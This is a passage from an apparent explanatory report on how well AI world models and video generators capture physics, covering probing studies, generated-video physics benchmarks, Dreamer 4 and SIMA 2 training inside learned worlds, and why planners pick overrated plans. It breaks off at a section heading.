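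A probe can show that a layer contains information that distinguishes the videos, but not that the model uses it, because the probe is trained on labelled impossible events and the model is not. For stronger evidence, Joseph and colleagues blocked the connections that compare nearby moments in the layers where the jump occurred. The probes' accuracy on impossible events fell from 78% to 52%, while accuracy at classifying still photographs fell only from 34% to 30%. This shows that the blocked connections help to produce the information. But the study examined only the part of V-JEPA 2 that encodes video, so it doesn't show that the part that makes predictions relies on this information.

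The location of the jump is also less certain than the first study suggests. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, a follow-up from May 2026, found no narrow zone. Its probes reached 69.8% accuracy at the first layer and 70.1% at the best layer. The high accuracy at the first layer may partly reflect simple visual cues.

Probes do worse on IntPhys 2, and their results depend heavily on how powerful the probe is. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports accuracies of roughly 55% to 68% on single videos. Video generation models scored about the same as models like V-JEPA 2. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) counted a scene as correct only if both possible videos scored as more plausible than both impossible ones, which would happen one time in six with random scores. Their best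 result was 73.9%, from VideoMAE, an older pixel-predicting model, using a probe that could compare different moments of the video. A simpler probe, given only an average over the whole clip, got 31.4% from the same model.

More powerful probes detect more, but they also do more of the processing. If a probe has to combine information across frames to detect that a ball has vanished, some of the physical reasoning may take place in the probe rather than in the model. A developer could still train such a probe to detect strange events, given labelled examples similar to those it will encounter.

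### General multimodal models

Meta runs a public leaderboard for IntPhys 2 and two other tests, both of which ask questions about videos and are open to general multimodal models. Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* scores submissions on these sets:

- For IntPhys 2, it uses the 344 videos with secret answers.
- For MVPBench, it uses about 5,000 items. The videos come in pairs that look almost the same but have opposite correct answers to the same question, so a model can't succeed by reacting to the setting or the wording.
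- For CausalVQA, it uses 793 pairs of questions. Foss, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *CausalVQA*, based them on real-world footage because earlier tests of physical reasoning mostly relied on simulation. The questions include what will happen next, what would have happened otherwise and what somebody should do to reach a goal.

Punzo and colleagues converted some MVPBench questions into a choice between plausible and implausible, and trained probes on V-JEPA's layers. The best probe got both videos right in 95.0% of pairs. This figure isn't comparable with the score of a multimodal model answering the original questions, because the probe had a narrower task and was trained on labelled examples.

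The multimodal scores on IntPhys 2 need similarly careful interpretation. Bordes and colleagues tested models that newer ones have since overtaken, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models also didn't receive dense video. Gemini's interface, for example, took one frame a second, so the experimenters stretched the videos to give it more frames. Most of the models did worse with more frames, and rewording the question could change a score considerably. The results show that multimodal models in 2025 couldn't do the task in this form, but they don't show how well the leading models of late 2026 would do.

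More recent tests of vision give some indication. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google's Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the same prompt, their average fell to 85.8%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more time to reason helped far less with visual perception than with text.

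The exam overstates how often models fail at everyday tasks, because its designers started from prompts that at least one model had already got wrong. It also uses text and still images rather than video, and only 16 of its prompts concern everyday physics. But the weakness it identifies could affect a surprise test, because a model that misjudges which object is in front of another can't reliably tell whether one has passed through the other, however well it reasons about solidity.

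*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (October 2026) similarly attributed 53% of 8,573 failed attempts by 24 multimodal models to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. Most of the rest came from wrong inferences about things the picture didn't show directly. Some failures are common to nearly all models. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models failed on the same 461 of 2,876 visual items in all three runs, before the designers added OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to the comparison.

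On *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2% of questions about spatial relations, such as which object is closer, compared with 87.2% for people, although the model and the people answered different subsets of the questions. People were right only 68.5% of the time when movement had changed the correct answer.

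## Measuring the physics in generated video

Surprise tests measure a model's predictions indirectly, through its prediction error. A video generation model outputs its predictions as video, so researchers can directly measure how fast a ball falls or where a beam of light goes. In the most detailed test of physics in generated video, from October 2026, the best model kept objects stable and recognisable in nearly every clip but earned only about half the marks for physics.

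### Copying familiar cases

*How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether video generators learn physical laws or imitate similar examples. The researchers simulated simple two-dimensional objects that moved at constant speed, collided or followed a parabola. The motion obeyed exact equations, so the researchers could measure any error in a model's predictions. They trained models of several sizes on different amounts of this video, then tested them on object speeds and sizes within the training range, on new combinations of familiar objects, and on object speeds and sizes outside the range.

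Within the training range, the predictions were almost perfect. Larger models and more varied data also improved performance on new combinations. Outside the training range, the models failed, and scale didn't help. In one variation, the training videos showed only slow and fast balls. When a test began with a ball at medium speed, the model tended to slow it down or speed it up to match the balls in its training videos. A model that had learned the rule "keep the same speed" would not do this, so Kang and colleagues concluded that the models copy the nearest training case. Colour had more influence than size, speed or shape on which case the models copied.

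In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues interpret the same results more hopefully, as a sign that video models can learn physical laws given enough data. The two interpretations differ over what counts as learning a law. A model that predicts well at every speed it will encounter may be good enough for a factory, but accidents often involve conditions missing from the training data.

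Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ACWM-Phys*, asked a similar question about action-conditioned models. They trained a separate model on each of eight simulated tasks, such as pushing cubes or pouring water, then changed one condition, such as the number of cubes. The error in the moving parts of the picture quadrupled when a robot arm reached into new parts of its workspace. It fell in the cube task, although cubes sometimes vanished. Xue and colleagues conclude that the models rely on visual patterns, and do better when a task is visually simple and needs few control signals. The rope task doesn't fully fit this conclusion, because only two numbers control the pusher, but changing the rope's length raised the error almost fivefold from a low starting point. Pixel error also doesn't show whether a model predicted the motion wrongly or drew an unfamiliar scene poorly.

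### Comparison with filmed experiments

Commercial generators train on real footage, which nobody can sort neatly into familiar and unfamiliar cases, so Motamed and colleagues filmed their own experiments for a test called Physics-IQ. It has 66 scenarios, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, each filmed twice from three angles. A model receives the first three seconds or a single frame, usually with a written description, and generates the next five seconds. The score depends on whether movement happens in the right places, at the right times and in the right amounts, and on how closely the pixels match those in the real footage. Two real takes of an experiment never match exactly, so a score of 100 represents how closely they agree.

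A version of Google's VideoPoet scored highest of the eight model versions, at 29.5. OpenAI's original Sora scored lowest, at 10.0, even though its videos looked the most realistic. Motamed and colleagues measured realism by showing Gemini 1.5 Pro a real and a generated video and asking which was generated. Gemini was right 55.6% of the time for Sora, close to guessing, and 75% to 87% of the time for the others.

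Across the eight versions, the correlation between realism and physical accuracy was −0.46, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.249). The conclusion that the two are unrelated has been influential, but eight data points are too few to rule out a relationship. Sora alone also determines the sign of this correlation, since the published scores give about +0.2 without it. Sora often cut to another view or moved the camera despite instructions, and the scoring penalises this regardless of how the objects behave. The results better support the narrower claim that footage realistic enough to fool an AI judge can still get events wrong. In a separate comparison of 25 scenarios, people never chose Sora's video over the real one as more physically plausible.

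*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) found that 69 of the test's 198 scoring videos had unclear or wrong descriptions. One described a tennis ball rolling towards a rubber duck without indicating its speed, so nobody could have known how hard it would hit. In 59 videos, including some of those 69, the scoring treated movement unrelated to the experiment, such as a turning platform, as part of the physics.

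The revision rewrites the descriptions, removes the unrelated movement and gives every video equal weight. For each video, it calculates four ratios, caps each at 1 and averages them. Three of the ratios divide the model's overlap with the real movement by the overlap between the two real takes. The fourth divides the pixel error between the real takes by the model's pixel error.

These changes reordered the six newer models that Rädsch and colleagues tested. Wan 2.2 fell from first to third, and xAI's Grok Imagine Video took the lead with 34.8. Under the original scoring, better descriptions alone doubled the score of OpenAI's Sora 2 from 12.7 to 25.3, largely by reducing unwanted camera movement. Sora 2's score with the original descriptions and scoring also fell over time, from 42.8 in a single run in October 2025 to 12.7 in April 2026. A score for a model that a company runs on its own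 servers may therefore hold only for the date of the test.

The revision didn't retest the link between realism and physics. It also keeps a basic limitation of the method. A generated video can lose marks for differing from the one outcome that was filmed, even if it obeys every physical law.

### Measuring the laws directly

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limitation by checking relationships that must hold in any correct video. Its 40 tasks cover mechanics, light, liquids, melting and freezing, magnetism and electricity, flowing sand and surface tension. Each task supplies a starting picture and a written description of the experiment. Eight models each generated four videos per task, 1,280 in all, and software tracked and measured the objects in them.

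One task shows a ball thrown at 45 degrees that returns to the height it started from. If v is the launch speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and air resistance is negligible, then:

maximum height H = v² sin²45° / 2g = v² / 4g

horizontal range R = v² sin 90° / g = v² / g

H / R = 1/4

The speed and gravity cancel in the ratio of the two distances, so the software can measure both in pixels without knowing the scale of the scene. The score for an error e is 1 / (1 + |e|/a), where a is the error that gives a score of 0.5, set at 0.10 for this task. If the ball rises 140 pixels and lands 400 pixels away, the ratio is 0.35, the error is 0.10 and the score is 0.5.

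A ball that followed the right curve at the wrong speeds would also pass this check. The other half of the task's physics score therefore depends on whether the ball's horizontal speed stays constant, its vertical speed changes at a constant rate, and its path fits a parabola.

The physics score makes up 85% of each video's total. The other 15% is a consistency score from 0 to 100, which an AI model assigns based on whether the required objects and events are visible and continuous. If the consistency score is below 80, the physics score counts as zero.

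ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 came first with an average of 57.76 out of 100, followed by MiniMax-H3 with 54.89. CogVideoX1.5 came last with 18.81. Seedance averaged 98 for consistency but 51 for physics. This gap is stronger evidence than the Physics-IQ correlation that coherent video can contain wrong physics, because it compares two scores for the same videos.

Results varied widely between tasks:

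| Task | Correct result | Error that halves the main score | Lowest to highest model score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid in connected vessels | Levels end up equal | The full height of the picture or more | 93.09–99.01 | 96.48 |
| Mirror reflection | Light leaves at the angle at which it arrived | 90 degrees | 0–96.15 | 33.73 |
| Free fall | Equal gains in speed in equal times | 0.10 | 18.03–34.54 | 26.61 |
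| Throw at 45 degrees | Height is a quarter of range | 0.10 | 0–39.01 | 17.67 |
| Floating ice melts | Water level stays the same | 5% of the vessel's height | 0–95.61 | 14.30 |
| Floating ice holding a stone melts | Water level falls | None; any measurable fall is correct | 0–15.00 | 3.45 |

The high scores for connected vessels are much less impressive than they look. A viewer would immediately notice if the two levels differed by a tenth of the picture's height, but a steady video with that error would still score about 96. In free fall, an error of 0.10 would lose half the marks for that measurement. The gap between 96.48 and 26.61 therefore partly reflects the marking scale.

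Free fall is nevertheless a real weakness. An object released from rest covers distances in the ratio 1:3:5 in successive equal intervals, and the test checks both this ratio and the gains in speed. All the available free-fall videos passed the consistency threshold, so they showed a recognisable fall. But their average physics score was only 13.88. An error of about 0.6 on both measurements would give that score.

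The stone task requires a chain of reasoning that ordinary footage rarely illustrates. While the stone is frozen into floating ice, it displaces water equal to its own weight. After the ice melts and the stone sinks, it displaces only its own volume. This is less water, because stone is denser than water, so the level falls. The melting ice doesn't change the level, because the meltwater fills exactly the volume the ice displaced.

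No model scored above zero for physics on this task, so the highest score, 15, came entirely from consistency. Most of the videos also failed the consistency threshold, which suggests that many never showed the complete process. Seedance's results are more informative because it got full marks for consistency. It scored 95.61 when plain ice melted, where the water level should stay the same, and 15.00 with the stone, where the level should change. A model that always kept the water level constant would get the same results. However, the software gives zero both when the level moves the wrong way and when the software can't measure a change, so the score doesn't show which happened.

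The consistency threshold has a large effect on the results. For example, water should expand by about 9% when it freezes. In a video where the water never froze, the height would be wrong by only 0.09, and lenient marking would give the video about 96 for physics. Wan 2.2 scored 95.76 for physics on this task but zero for consistency, so its total was zero. It was probably right to reject those videos, but the threshold makes the total depend on an AI model's judgement. Only 56.9% of videos in the hardest group of tasks passed the threshold, compared with 89.4% in the easiest, so low scores on hard tasks reflect both wrong physics and events that never properly happened.

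Gao and colleagues checked the measuring software in two ways. First, they ran it on 480 animations computed from the correct equations. These scored 97.5 on average, so the software gives high scores to correct physics when the pictures are clean and simple. Second, they compared its rankings of generated videos with a human rater's, and the two agreed on 51.6% of 917 pairs. An AI model that scored the videos directly agreed with the human rater on 43.4%, and human raters agreed with one another on only 56.6%. Ties counted as a possible answer, so guessing would not give 50%. People may miss an error of 0.10 in a height-to-range ratio, so the disagreement doesn't prove that the software is wrong, but it does mean that human judgement only weakly confirms the scores.

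The test also included no video models from Google or OpenAI, so another model available in October 2026 might have beaten the top score of 57.76 among the eight tested.

### Changing one condition at a time

A model could pass every test above and still be of little use for choosing an action. For example, it might generate convincing videos of a car braking but show the same stopping distance whether the driver brakes gently or hard. Each video would look right on its own, but comparing them would not help a planner choose how hard to brake.

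*What-If World* (Cai, Song et al., 2026) tests for this failure with 319 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair start from the same real picture, taken from a car's camera or a robot laboratory, and differ in one physical condition. For example, one asks for a slow crawl forward and the other for a rapid launch. Neither prompt states the outcome. Gemini 3.1 Pro judges each video separately, then the two together.

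The paired score is the average of four pass rates:

- **Action:** the two videos show visibly different actions, as requested.
- **Physics:** the motion is the same until the changed condition takes effect, then differs plausibly.
- **Background:** the rest of the scene stays nearly identical.
- **Outcome:** the final states differ in the direction that physics predicts.

Grok Imagine had the best paired score of the nine models, 51.7%, just ahead of Google's Veo 3.1 at 50.9%. The four open-source models averaged 27.8%. A model that produced the same video twice despite the change could score 25%, because it would pass the background check and fail the other three. The outcome check alone measures causal sensitivity more clearly. Veo and Grok passed it about 45% of the time, and the open-source models passed it between 11% and 17% of the time.

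Cai and colleagues emphasise the difference between single and paired scores. HunyuanVideo-1.5 passed the physics check on 64.4% of single videos but only 12.2% of pairs. They attribute such gaps to models making plausible videos that don't reflect the changed condition. But their breakdown suggests that this failure is fairly rare on its own. In 314 pairs, both videos passed every single-video check, and the outcome was wrong in only 8.3% of those pairs. The nine models produced nearly 2,900 pairs, so in most pairs at least one video had already failed a check, for instance because it didn't show the requested action. The errors in the 8.3% still matter, because a user would see no sign of them in either video.

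Success depended on which condition changed. On average across the models, the outcome was right in 40.4% of pairs that changed the force or extent of an action, but in only 14.2% of pairs that changed surface friction and 7.4% that changed an object's mass. Cai and colleagues suggest that models respond to what is visible. A fast launch looks different from a slow one almost at once, whereas a light cup and a heavy block may look the same until something moves them. Models also struggled with timing. When asked to show a car speeding up before or after the car in front did, they often produced almost the same final gap in both cases.

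Gemini's judgements agreed with human labels 82.3% of the time on a sample of 421, nearly as often as people agreed with each other (84.0%). A larger source of uncertainty is that each model generated only one video per prompt. Generators start from random noise, so two videos can differ even if their prompts are identical. Generating several videos per prompt would show whether a difference came from the changed condition or from chance. The prompts were also text, and a model given steering angles or motor commands might respond more reliably.

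### What human viewers see

Human raters can catch failures that measuring software would miss, such as liquid that disappears. For *PhyGround*, Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) recruited 459 people to rate videos that eight models generated from 250 prompts. Each person rated about 13 videos. They scored each video from 1 to 5 on its general quality and on how well it followed the physical laws that applied to it, which were two to four from a list of 13.

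Wan 2.2's large version and Veo 3.1 tied for the highest average score, 3.28, but Wan did better on solid objects and Veo on liquids and light. Across all the models, solid objects scored lowest (2.79), followed by liquids (3.08) and light (3.24). V-JEPA had similar difficulty with collisions and solidity in surprise tests, although the methods are too different to show a common cause.

Unlike What-If World, PhyGround gives the model a description of what should happen, for instance that a ball will reach the edge of a table and fall off. This makes rating easier because raters know the intended result, but it tests whether a model can show a described event rather than whether it can predict one. The low scores are more striking because the models were given the outcome.

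The ratings also show that an AI judge can score physics much lower than people do. On one Veo video of a teapot turning in front of a mirror, people gave the reflection 4.7 out of 5, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 1 because it wrongly decided that the reflection broke the laws of optics. For solid objects, Gemini's average rating was 1.76 without detailed questions to guide it and 2.29 with them, compared with 2.95 from people. What-If World asks its judge narrow yes-or-no questions, which may explain why that judge agrees better with people.

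### Whether scale or extra training closes the gaps

Larger models usually do better, but the available comparisons don't isolate size, because versions of a model can also differ in design and training. In PhyGround, the version of Wan 2.2 with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) scored 3.28, and the version with 5 billion scored 2.63. Nvidia's Cosmos rose from 2.58 at 2 billion parameters to 2.91 at 14 billion. Size doesn't predict performance across model families. In What-If World, a 2-billion-parameter Cosmos model beat the other three open-source models, all of which were larger.

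The gains from model size are also modest compared with the remaining errors. On Physics-IQ Verified, the 16-billion-parameter version of Nvidia's Cosmos 3 scored 37.3 when given a single starting frame, and the 64-billion-parameter version scored 42.7. When given video, they scored 46.5 and 48.0. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) reports these figures alongside a method that improves the physics in generated video through further training of a finished model (post-training).

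The method adds a small set of internal slots to the generator to hold a forecast of how the scene will develop. A separate JEPA model, whose weights stay fixed, makes the forecast from the starting frame. During post-training, the generator also learns to bring the contents of the slots closer to the JEPA model's description of what happened next. The training videos include physics demonstrations, simulations and robot footage, but none from Physics-IQ.

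This raised the smaller Cosmos 3 model from 37.3 to 43.6 with a single starting frame, slightly above the score of the model four times its size, and from 46.5 to 49.5 with starting video. Generating ten candidates and using the slots to pick one raised the scores to 45.8 and 52.1. The smaller of two Wan 2.2 models gained only 1.5 points, from 27.7 to 29.2. Ordinary post-training on the same videos barely changed that model's score, so the gain probably came from the slots and not just the extra footage.

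A separate experiment in the same paper reached 55.1, but it doesn't show that the method generalises to new physics. The model trained on centre-camera recordings of the Physics-IQ experiments and was tested on left- and right-camera recordings of the same experiments. The method scored 8.7 points higher than ordinary training on the same recordings, so the comparison between methods is still useful.

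Gains from specialised training can also be uneven. Gao and colleagues tested Wan 2.2 and VBVR-Wan2.2, a version with additional training on synthetic reasoning tasks. The models' overall scores were close, at 35.66 and 37.79 respectively. On mirror reflection, the specialised version scored 95.75 and the original scored zero. On a bouncing ball, which should rise less after each bounce, the original scored 85.66 and the specialised version scored zero because its videos failed the consistency threshold. A developer who tested only reflection would have concluded that the training had fixed the model's physics.

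Scale and post-training have therefore narrowed the gaps but not closed them. Rädsch and colleagues found that developers already use Physics-IQ as a target for improving their models, so future gains on it will be harder to interpret. A higher score could reflect better physics or closer fitting to the benchmark's 66 known experiments, and researchers could distinguish the two only by testing models on new experiments.

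## Planning inside a learned world: games and simulation

A world model with faulty physics can still work for planning, as long as its errors don't change which action looks best. Games are convenient for testing this because an agent can learn from a model of a game and then play the real one. In Minecraft, an agent that had practised only inside a video-trained world model obtained a diamond in 0.7% of its games. A year later, a team of language-model agents finished the whole game without a video world model.

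### From rollouts to actions

*Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) runs a planner called WebDreamer, which helps an agent operate software. The agent proposes three possible actions. A multimodal model serves as the world model and simulates each action three times. In each simulation, it predicts how the action will change the screen, then proposes a next action and predicts its effect, repeating this for a set number of steps. The same model then rates each simulation ten times, giving 1 for success, 0.5 for being on the right track and 0 otherwise. The agent carries out the action with the highest average rating and starts again.

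Planning like this costs time at every decision. Training a policy in rollouts does the work in advance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains how the Dreamer family of agents does it. The policy chooses an action, the world model predicts the next state, another network predicts the reward, and the cycle repeats. Because a rollout has to stop somewhere, a further network called the critic estimates how much reward would follow. The policy learns to choose actions that lead to a high total, which the program calculates backwards from the end of the rollout:

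total(t) = reward(t) + γ × [(1 − λ) × critic(t+1) + λ × total(t+1)]

γ is slightly below 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. λ is between 0 and 1 and sets how much the calculation relies on the rest of the rollout rather than on the critic. Every other quantity on the right-hand side is a prediction, so an error in any of the networks can lead the policy to learn bad behavior.

### Diamonds from recorded play

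Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap used this method to build Dreamer 4 (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025). Its task was to find a diamond in Minecraft, starting with nothing in a randomly generated world. A player has to gather wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, make better tools and then dig for the diamond. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

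Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of gameplay video from hired players, at 20 frames a second. The recordings included every key press and mouse movement, and a log of events in the game. The world model first learned to predict the video from earlier frames and actions. The agent then learned to imitate the players and to predict rewards for 20 smaller tasks, and finally practised in rollouts generated by the world model. It never interacted with the real game during training. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview that now covers Dreamer 4, likens this sequence to how developers train language models, first on recorded data and then by reinforcement learning on what the model generates.

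Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 hour-long games. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found diamonds in about seven games. An agent built on Gemma 3, Google's open multimodal model, imitated the same hired players and made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. An older OpenAI agent, trained on 270,000 hours of YouTube footage with automatically guessed actions, rarely got beyond making sticks. However, a simple imitation agent trained on the hired players' recordings also beat OpenAI's agent, so accurate action labels and newer methods explain part of Dreamer 4's lead over it. Practising in rollouts helped most with the hardest items.

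During the test, the Dreamer 4 agent received a fixed sequence of prompts telling it which smaller task to do next, so it didn't work out the route to a diamond by itself. Its training also gave it little reason to look far ahead, because with a discount factor (γ) of 0.997 per step, a reward one minute away counts for only about 3% of its value. Dreamer 4 is therefore good evidence that an agent can learn physical skills from a world model, but weaker evidence that it can learn to make long plans.

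The diamond agent used action labels for all 2,541 hours. In a separate experiment, Hafner and colleagues trained world models on all the video but supplied the actions for only part of it. They scored how closely the predicted frames matched the real ones, with 0% for a model trained without actions and 100% for a model trained with all of them. With 10 hours of actions, the model scored 53% on one standard measure of picture quality and 75% on another. With 100 hours, it scored 85% and 100%. What the model learned about actions also carried over to two parts of the game for which it had seen video but no actions, where it scored 76% and 80%.

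These results support the idea that a model can learn most of what it needs from unlabelled video and attach actions to it later. But the unlabelled footage came from the same game and players as the labelled footage, which makes the task much easier than learning from internet video. The predictions also covered only 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds, and nobody built a diamond-finding agent using the model trained with 100 hours of actions.

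To test what Dreamer 4's world model had learned, a person tried to play Minecraft inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 of 16 in the best earlier Minecraft model. In that earlier model, a large structure could appear after the player placed only a few blocks. Dreamer 4's model retains only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

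### Worlds on demand

Dreamer 4's model covers a single game. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind previewed in August 2025, generates a new world from a text description or a starting image, and the user explores it in real time with a keyboard and mouse. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds* reports that sessions lasted a few minutes, agents could take only certain actions, and simulations of several agents were unreliable. Genie 3 accepted only camera movements and one general "interact" command, so Hafner and colleagues couldn't compare it with their own model, and an agent can practise little besides navigation in it.

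Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 agent is a small Gemini model trained further on recordings of people playing video games, and then through practice in those games. It receives the screen image and outputs key presses and mouse movements. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a trial in realistic city and nature scenes generated by Genie 3, where the agent found its way to particular places although it had trained only in games and research simulations. The trial was qualitative, so the paper gives examples of success but no success rate.

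In a second experiment, SIMA 2 practised in Genie 3's worlds. A Gemini model scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, and SIMA 2 then trained on its own scored attempts. Its scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more. The practice tasks were set in cities, but its scores also rose on most of the test tasks, which were set in nature and included walking to a red mushroom.

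The improvement on new scenes suggests that SIMA 2 learned more than a few memorised routes. But Genie 3 generated both sets of scenes and Gemini scored the agent in both, so the agent may have partly learned quirks of Genie 3's scenes and Gemini's scoring. The team had adjusted Gemini's instructions to match human preferences on a small set of recordings, which makes the scoring problem less likely but doesn't rule it out. The team didn't test whether the practice helped outside Genie 3.

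Google has since made these worlds more widely available. In January, it announced access for subscribers to its AI Ultra plan in the United States (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*). In May, it said it would add real locations from Street View. According to heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, the researchers are more interested in training robots and simulating disasters than in games. In October, Google introduced a successor, Genie 4, with sound, more natural human movement and steering by Gemini models (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026, *Genie 4*). The announcement also promises "advanced physics". Google opened Genie 4 to Ultra subscribers on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). For planning, it would be useful to know how often Genie 4 gets the effect of an action wrong and how well skills learned in it carry over to other settings.

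### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Ha and Schmidhuber's *Doom* agents exploited flaws in a learned model's predictions of the game. Model exploitation can also happen without an agent discovering a trick, and it does whenever a planner compares many options using imperfect estimates and picks the one estimated to be best.

Suppose that a planner compares 100 plans, all truly worth 0, and that the model's estimates of their worth have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, which will be about 2.5 on average. With 1,000 plans, all still worth 0, the highest estimate will average about 3.2.

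Now suppose that one of the plans is truly worth 1. More searching makes the planner less likely to pick it, because there are more worthless plans that might get a lucky error:

| Plans compared | Apparent value of the winner, if all are worth 0 | Chance of picking the good plan, if exactly one is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | 63% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2% |

The size of the errors matters as much as the number of plans. If their standard deviation were 0.2 instead of 1, the planner would pick the good plan out of 100 nearly every time. A world model can be imperfect as long as its errors are small compared with the differences between plans.

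The errors of real models are correlated. Overrating every plan by the same amount is harmless because it doesn't change the ranking. But many planners search by varying the best plans found so far, so if the model overrates one kind of plan, such as taking corners too fast, the search will concentrate on plans of that kind. Averaging several rollouts of each plan, as WebDreamer does, reduces random errors but not mistakes that the model makes every time.

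Such mistakes are most likely where the model had little training data. *A Definition and Roadmap* points out that safety-critical failures may never appear in a fixed set of training data, and a planner can't plan around a crash that its model doesn't predict. Dreamer 4 reduces the problem by penalising the policy for straying far from how people play, which also limits how much the policy can improve on human play.

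Model exploitation also makes a plan's predicted score a poor safety check. The plans with the highest scores tend to be the most overrated, so a supervisor who approves any plan above a certain score will approve many whose scores are too high.

### Good forecasts, bad plans

A planner can also fail by scoring accurate forecasts badly. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies LeWorldModel, a small JEPA model that predicts how an action will change a scene. The planner turns a picture of the goal into a vector. It then runs many action sequences through the model and picks the one whose final predicted vector is closest to the goal's.

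This goes wrong when two situations have similar vectors but getting from one to the other takes many steps. If the goal is just behind a wall, a plan that ends with the agent pressed against the near side may score better than one that goes round through a doorway, even if the model predicts the results of both plans correctly.

LeWorldModel had learned to predict one step at a time. Li and colleagues trained it to predict several steps in a row from its own earlier predictions, as it must when planning. They also added a small network, trained on recordings, that estimates whether one state is reachable from another within a given number of steps. If one state followed another after eight steps in a recording, the pair counted as reachable within ten steps but not within five.

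The planner can then use these estimates to favour plans that bring the goal within reach:

adjusted cost = distance to goal × (1 − weight × estimated reachability)

Suppose the plan that ends at the wall has a distance of 1 and a reachability of 0, and the plan that goes through the doorway has a distance of 4 and a reachability of 0.9. With a weight of 0.85, their adjusted costs are 1 and 0.94, so the planner chooses the doorway.

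Li and colleagues compared the result with the original model after extra training, so that training time alone couldn't explain the difference:

| Simulated task | Original model | With the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | 52.8% | 83.6% |
| TwoRoom | 88.8% | 98.0% |
| Reacher | 82.8% | 87.2% |
| Cube | 72.8% | 76.0% |
| Push-T | 91.2% | 90.8% |

The large gain on Wall fits the explanation, since straight-line distance is most misleading around obstacles. Predicting several steps in a row raised success there to 69.6% by itself, and adding the reachability training raised it to 74.8%. The rest of the gain came from using the reachability estimates during planning. The differences on Reacher and Cube are smaller than the variation between groups of test episodes and may be due to chance.

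The problem also depends on the model. DINO-WM, an earlier model that uses a large pretrained image network, reached 96% on Wall without these changes. But it took 4.5 seconds to score 512 candidate plans on Push-T, while the modified LeWorldModel scored 1,024 in 0.035 seconds. These results show that accurate prediction doesn't prove a model can plan, but because all the tasks are small simulations, they don't show how often larger models have this problem.

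### Does video training improve reasoning?

Some researchers hope that video training will also improve general reasoning. The best-known evidence is *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), by Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They gave the video generation model Veo 3 a picture and an instruction, such as to move a mark through a maze, and had it generate a video of the solution. Veo 3 had no special training for these tasks. It solved 78% of five-by-five mazes in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2. The researchers suggest that a video model can work through a problem frame by frame, much as a language model does in words.

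Counting the best of ten attempts is generous, because a planner would also need to know which attempt was right. Veo 3 also uses a language model to rewrite the user's instructions, so some of the reasoning might have happened in that model. The researchers checked this by giving several of the tasks to Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, and it couldn't reliably solve them from the picture. Guo, Chen and colleagues were more sceptical in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025). They found that Veo 3 did well at keeping short scenes consistent but poorly at long chains of cause and effect, strict geometry and abstract logic.

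Tests from 2026 give further reasons for caution. In Physics-IQ Verified, Rädsch and colleagues, including two researchers from the Veo 3 study, ask how to distinguish a model that reasons about the physical world from one that only produces plausible motion. In the tests of generated video, Veo 3.1 often failed to change the outcome when a condition changed, and extra training on reasoning tasks barely raised Wan 2.2's overall physics score.

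Even if video models can solve visual puzzles, training on video may not make a multimodal model better at mathematics, science or planning a project. To test whether it does, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models with equal computing budgets, one with video and one with other data in its place, and compare them on problems that involve no video. Companies haven't published such a comparison for their leading models.

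Dreamer 4 and SIMA 2 provide some indirect but mixed evidence. In Minecraft, an agent that started from Dreamer 4's video-trained network imitated players better than one that started from Gemma 3 or from scratch. The network had evidently learned something useful for acting by predicting video, but the agent was tested in the same game that the video showed.

In SIMA 2's case, the team measured how training on gameplay changed the underlying Gemini model's scores on tests of other abilities, relative to its original scores:

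| Test | After imitating players | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science | −16.3% | −19.5% |

*SIMA 2* calls these losses minor, but losing a quarter of the mathematics score is substantial. The losses don't show that video harms reasoning, because SIMA 2 was also learning to press keys, and specialised training often makes a model forget other skills. They do show that learning to act in simulated worlds doesn't automatically improve reasoning elsewhere. General reasoning ability doesn't automatically make a model good at games either. Without gameplay training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the game tasks and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0%.

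### Plans that last for hours

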